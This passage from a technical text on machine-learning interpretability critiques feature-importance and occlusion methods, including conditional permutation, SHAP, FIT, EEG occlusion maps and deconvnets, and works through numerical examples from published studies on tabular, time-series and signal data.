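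Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) calculated how large the reduction should be in the ten-feature simulation in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. If a feature's importance counts only the information that the other columns lack, a correlation of 0.9 between the two features lowers the importance of each from 0.167 to 0.033.

Their method predicts each column from the others and shuffles only the part that the prediction misses. It first converts every column to a bell curve to keep the new values in range. They applied it to 506 records of Boston house prices, using a linear model that included products of pairs of columns. Ordinary shuffling of the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. Their restricted shuffling raised it by 0.72. The products make such a model especially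 sensitive to ordinary shuffling, because a large value in one column multiplies any mismatch in the other.

SHAP had the same trouble with this model. For a house with a predicted price of 6.0, it gave the property tax rate a score of 448, and the model predicted a price of −1,000 for one of the altered rows used to compute that score. A random forest was much less affected, as expected, since it averages prices from the training data and can't predict outside their range. Knockoffs, a second method for generating realistic values, left the zoning score at 54. Two fills meant to respect the correlations thus gave zoning scores that differed by a factor of 75, so the reliability of a conditional fill depends on how well it models the data.

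### Gaps in a sequence

In a time series, each value also has to fit the values before and after it. *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* (2026) lists trends, continuity and recurring patterns among the properties an altered series must preserve. Most fills used for occlusion break at least one of these properties.

Take five heart-rate readings, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and an alarm model whose output is the largest rise between neighbouring readings. The output is 10. Now cover the third and fourth readings:

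| Fill | Series after covering | Output | Occlusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 60, 70, 0, 0, 100 | 100 | −90 |
| Average of the series | 60, 70, 80, 80, 100 | 20 | −10 |
| Last value carried forward | 60, 70, 70, 70, 100 | 30 | −20 |
| Straight line across the gap | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 10 | 0 |

The scores are negative because the fills created jumps that the patient never had. They could be misread as evidence that the covered readings were suppressing the alarm. Filling with a straight line creates no jumps, but it restores the trend and so removes nothing.

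Occluding a value in a time series doesn't change the later values it influenced. Suppose a drug given at noon lowers a patient's blood pressure at one o'clock, and a model predicts the risk of fainting from the one o'clock reading alone. Occluding the noon dose leaves that reading in place, so the dose scores zero. The score is correct about the model, but a doctor could easily take it to mean that the drug had nothing to do with the risk. Measuring the dose's effect would also require replacing the later readings with the values the patient would have had without the drug. Estimating those values takes a causal model of the patient, which occlusion doesn't provide.

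### Series with planted answers

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested whether attribution methods, including occlusion, find the informative values in time series where those values are known. They generated 70 datasets, most with 50 features over 50 time steps. In a chosen block of features and times, they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The networks included recurrent, convolutional and transformer designs, and the paper reports results only for those with over 95% accuracy.

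Many maps were hardly better than random ones. The methods usually found the right time steps but then marked nearly every feature within them. For occlusion, this may be partly because the window covered several features together, within one time step or across several, which spreads credit across the group. Unlike neighbouring pixels, neighbouring features in a table may be next to each other only because of the order in which someone entered them.

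Networks that lost accuracy quickly in a deletion test often had maps with the lowest precision and recall. The masking values came from the same distribution as the data, so unfamiliar inputs can't easily explain this. But a network may not need the whole planted block, as Ismail and colleagues acknowledge, so a map can miss some of it and still be faithful.

The proposed remedy handles time and features separately. It masks a whole time step, measures how much the attribution map changes, and then does the same for single features at the important steps. The score is the product of the two results. Combined with plain gradients on one convolutional design, this method improved the map but left it far from reliable. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.331 to 0.399 when the block stayed in the middle, and from 0.225 to 0.335 when it moved.

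### Replacing readings with forecasts

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, used a more realistic fill. Their method, FIT, trains a generator to forecast the next readings from the past. It then asks how well one new reading explains the latest change in the model's prediction when forecasts replace the other new readings:

score = KL(new prediction, old prediction) − KL(new prediction, prediction with only this reading known)

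The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they match. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 0.2 to 0.8 when new readings arrive. If only the new heart rate is known and the other readings are forecast, the average prediction is 0.7. The divergence of the new prediction from the old one is 0.832, and its divergence from this average is 0.026. The score for heart rate is the difference, 0.806, so heart rate accounts for nearly all of the change. Like showing one region of an image alone, this method can give high scores to two redundant readings.

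The researchers compared FIT with occlusion using random values, and with a version that draws replacements from the feature's own recorded values. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for three artificial datasets with known answers:

| Dataset | FIT | Occlusion, recorded values | Occlusion, random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.866 | 0.932 | 0.894 |
| State | 0.171 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
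| Switch | 0.159 | 0.048 | 0.031 |

In the spike data, the label changes when the first spike appears in one particular feature, and occlusion did better than FIT. In the other two datasets, a hidden state determines which feature the label depends on, and FIT did much better. But the answer key for the state data counts a feature as important only at the moment the state changes, although the feature determines the label's probability for as long as the state lasts. This favours FIT, which scores changes in the prediction, and penalises a map that correctly marks the feature throughout.

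Tonekaboni and colleagues also used hospital records, for which the correct importance scores are unknown. They removed each patient's 50 highest-scoring readings by carrying the previous value forward. For predicting death, this lowered the model's AUROC by 0.133 with FIT's ranking and by 0.095 with random-value occlusion, though the margins of error overlap. For predicting treatments such as ventilation, occlusion's ranking produced a slightly larger drop than FIT's, 0.058 against 0.050. FIT's forecasts cover only the current time step, so detecting the effect of a reading hours later would require a generator that forecasts several steps at once.

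### When the fill looks like one of the classes

A fill can also favour one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* that a classifier may learn to associate a value such as zero with a particular class. Replacing important readings with zero could then strengthen a prediction of that class. They mention earlier work in which, for most datasets, the predicted label changed for at most about 60% of series under any of 16 ways of altering them.

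In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted a single shape, such as a pulse or a wave, in noisy series of 150 steps. In half of the datasets, the shape was twice as tall in class 1 as in class 0. Erasing the tall shape makes a series look more like class 0, but erasing the short one can't make a series look like class 1. The network's score for class 0 may therefore rise when the short shape is erased, and an occlusion map may give that shape a negative score.

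One study tested occlusion and two gradient methods, using both zeros and noise to replace deleted values in the deletion test. A map's accuracy in locating the planted shape correlated only weakly with its deletion score, and the two measures often differed on which class had the better maps. An average over both classes can therefore hide the fact that a method works for only one of them.

### A quarter of a second of brain activity

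For example, Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained a convolutional network to detect depression from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They used recordings from 70 people with depression and 70 without, and the network classified 91% of people correctly. Each input was a two-second segment with 400 samples from each of 19 electrodes.

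The occlusion maps were made by setting a window of 50 samples from one electrode to zero, recording the drop in the class probability, and repeating this as the window moved in steps of 25 samples. That gives 15 positions per electrode and 285 per segment. The final scores are averages of the absolute values over time and people, so they don't show whether an electrode's signal counted for or against depression.

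The window lasts a quarter of a second, which covers two and a half cycles of a rhythm at 10 cycles per second but only half a cycle of one at 2 cycles per second. Both rhythms would normally continue in the rest of the segment and at nearby electrodes, so covering 50 of the 7,600 values may remove little that the network can't get from the rest of the input. The fill is also unusual, since a living brain rarely produces a perfectly flat signal at a single electrode for a quarter of a second.

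The preprocessing subtracts the average of all 19 electrodes from each one, so the values at any moment add up to zero. This adds a dependence like the one between income and tax, because any electrode can be calculated from the other 18. A flat gap in just one electrode breaks that dependence. A perfect conditional fill would restore the original values exactly, so every electrode would get a score of zero.

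Šarčević and Frid compared occlusion with four other methods:

| Methods compared | Rank correlation of the electrodes |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients and shuffling | 0.89 |
| Grad-CAM and shuffling | 0.87 |
| DeepSHAP and each of the others | 0.36 to 0.44 |

The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks because two of the methods use similar calculations. Grad-CAM can't separate electrodes, so the researchers supplemented it with the input multiplied by its gradient. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline uses the same product, but with an averaged gradient. Occlusion scored highest for consistent rankings, at 0.428 against 0.303 to 0.355 for the other methods, but its rankings could still be wrong if the flat gap disturbs some electrodes more than others.

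The combined ranking put electrodes over the right side and back of the head first. Several methods with different fill values support this ranking, so it is less likely to depend on the 50-sample window. The maps over time were unstable and showed no interpretable short patterns, so the researchers reported averages. Short patterns may not exist, or a quarter-second window may be the wrong size to find them. The researchers tried two baselines for integrated gradients but only zeros for occlusion. Repeating the occlusion maps with shorter and longer windows, and with gaps filled from other segments, would help distinguish these explanations.

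### Eighteen values of a pulse

Occlusion is easier to interpret when researchers know how the signal arises. In *Applicability evaluation of selected xAI methods for machine learning algorithms*, Dimitrova, Kozhuharov and Petkov (2025) studied networks that find pulses from particles hitting a crystal. The simulated pulses rise in 10 nanoseconds and fall over about 300. The networks output each pulse's height at its time of arrival and zero at all other times.

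The researchers set 18 consecutive values to zero, moved this mask along the signal and plotted the total error. In all three networks, the error rose sharply when the mask covered the start of a pulse, and in two it peaked again near the pulse's maximum. The error returned to its usual level when the mask covered the long decay. The researchers concluded that the networks rely on the rise and the peak.

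The finding about the decay holds up well. A mask over part of the decay ends with a sudden jump back to the signal, which resembles a new pulse, yet the error stayed low. Redundancy could explain why no single stretch of 18 values matters, but a second experiment makes this explanation unlikely. The researchers masked a whole pulse and uncovered it one value at a time from the start. The error reached its minimum with fewer than 30 values visible, when most of the decay was still hidden.

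The exact position of the minimum is less certain. In the best network, it came at 18 values, the same as the width of the last filter, and a network with a filter 14 values wide reached its minimum earlier. This supports a link between filter width and the amount of signal needed. But the error rose again as more of the pulse appeared, so the network did better on a pulse cut off and followed by zeros than on a complete one. The artificial ending may have helped, because the background noise averages 10 millivolts and a stretch of exact zeros is therefore both lower and smoother than a real quiet period.

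After adding the rise time, Dimitrova and colleagues estimate that two pulses must be about 30 nanoseconds apart for a network to separate them. Earlier tests on independent data gave a limit of just over 10 nanoseconds. Filling the gap with simulated noise instead of zeros would show how much of the pattern comes from the zeros. The sliding mask should also be tried at widths other than 18, because that width matched the filter in two of the networks.

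### A waveform is harder to recognise than a dog

Deconvnet pictures are easier to interpret when viewers can recognise what they show, and they lose much of this advantage on signals. A viewer who sees a dog's face in a projection can compare it with the photograph. This doesn't prove that the projection is faithful, but it gives the viewer a way to question it. Few people could look at a projected brain wave and tell a learned pattern from an artefact of the projection.

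Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021), in *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, applied a deconvnet to a network that predicts a person's sex from two seconds of EEG. The network classified 80.6% of segments correctly. Its first four convolutional layers use max pooling, which provides the switches the deconvnet needs. The projected waveforms were hard to read, so the researchers calculated their frequency content.

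The projections had a fairly even mix of frequencies, which the researchers took as a sign that the network gives all frequencies similar weight. The method itself could produce much of this evenness, because unpooling leaves isolated spikes, and a spike contains every frequency equally. The transposed filters reshape the spikes, but filters only a few samples wide can't isolate a narrow frequency band. Projecting the same segments through a network with random weights would show how much of the evenness comes from training, but the paper doesn't report this control.

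Very few of the 100 filters in the last convolutional layer were active, so there was little to project back. For the class outputs, the researchers switched to gradient saliency because they thought the deconvnet couldn't be used on fully connected layers, although Mahendran and Vedaldi had projected back from class scores. The saliency maps emphasised the same frequencies for both sexes, so they couldn't show how the sexes differed.

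Activation maximisation was more informative. Inputs constructed for the "male" output peaked at 7 to 8 cycles per second, unlike those for "female". Truong and colleagues then compared real recordings and found that the sexes differed at 5 to 8 cycles per second and at somewhat higher frequencies. This confirms that the information is in the data. They could have tested whether the network uses it by filtering that band out of the recordings and measuring how the network's predictions changed.

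Many other signal models don't suit the deconvnet. The pulse-finding networks of Dimitrova and colleagues have convolutional layers but no pooling, so they provide no switches. Standard recurrent networks and transformers don't have max-pooling layers either, and recurrent networks usually pass on negative values, so Zeiler and Fergus's reason for rectifying the signal on the way back doesn't apply to them. Researchers can still use occlusion on all of these models, but they have to justify their choice of fill and window.
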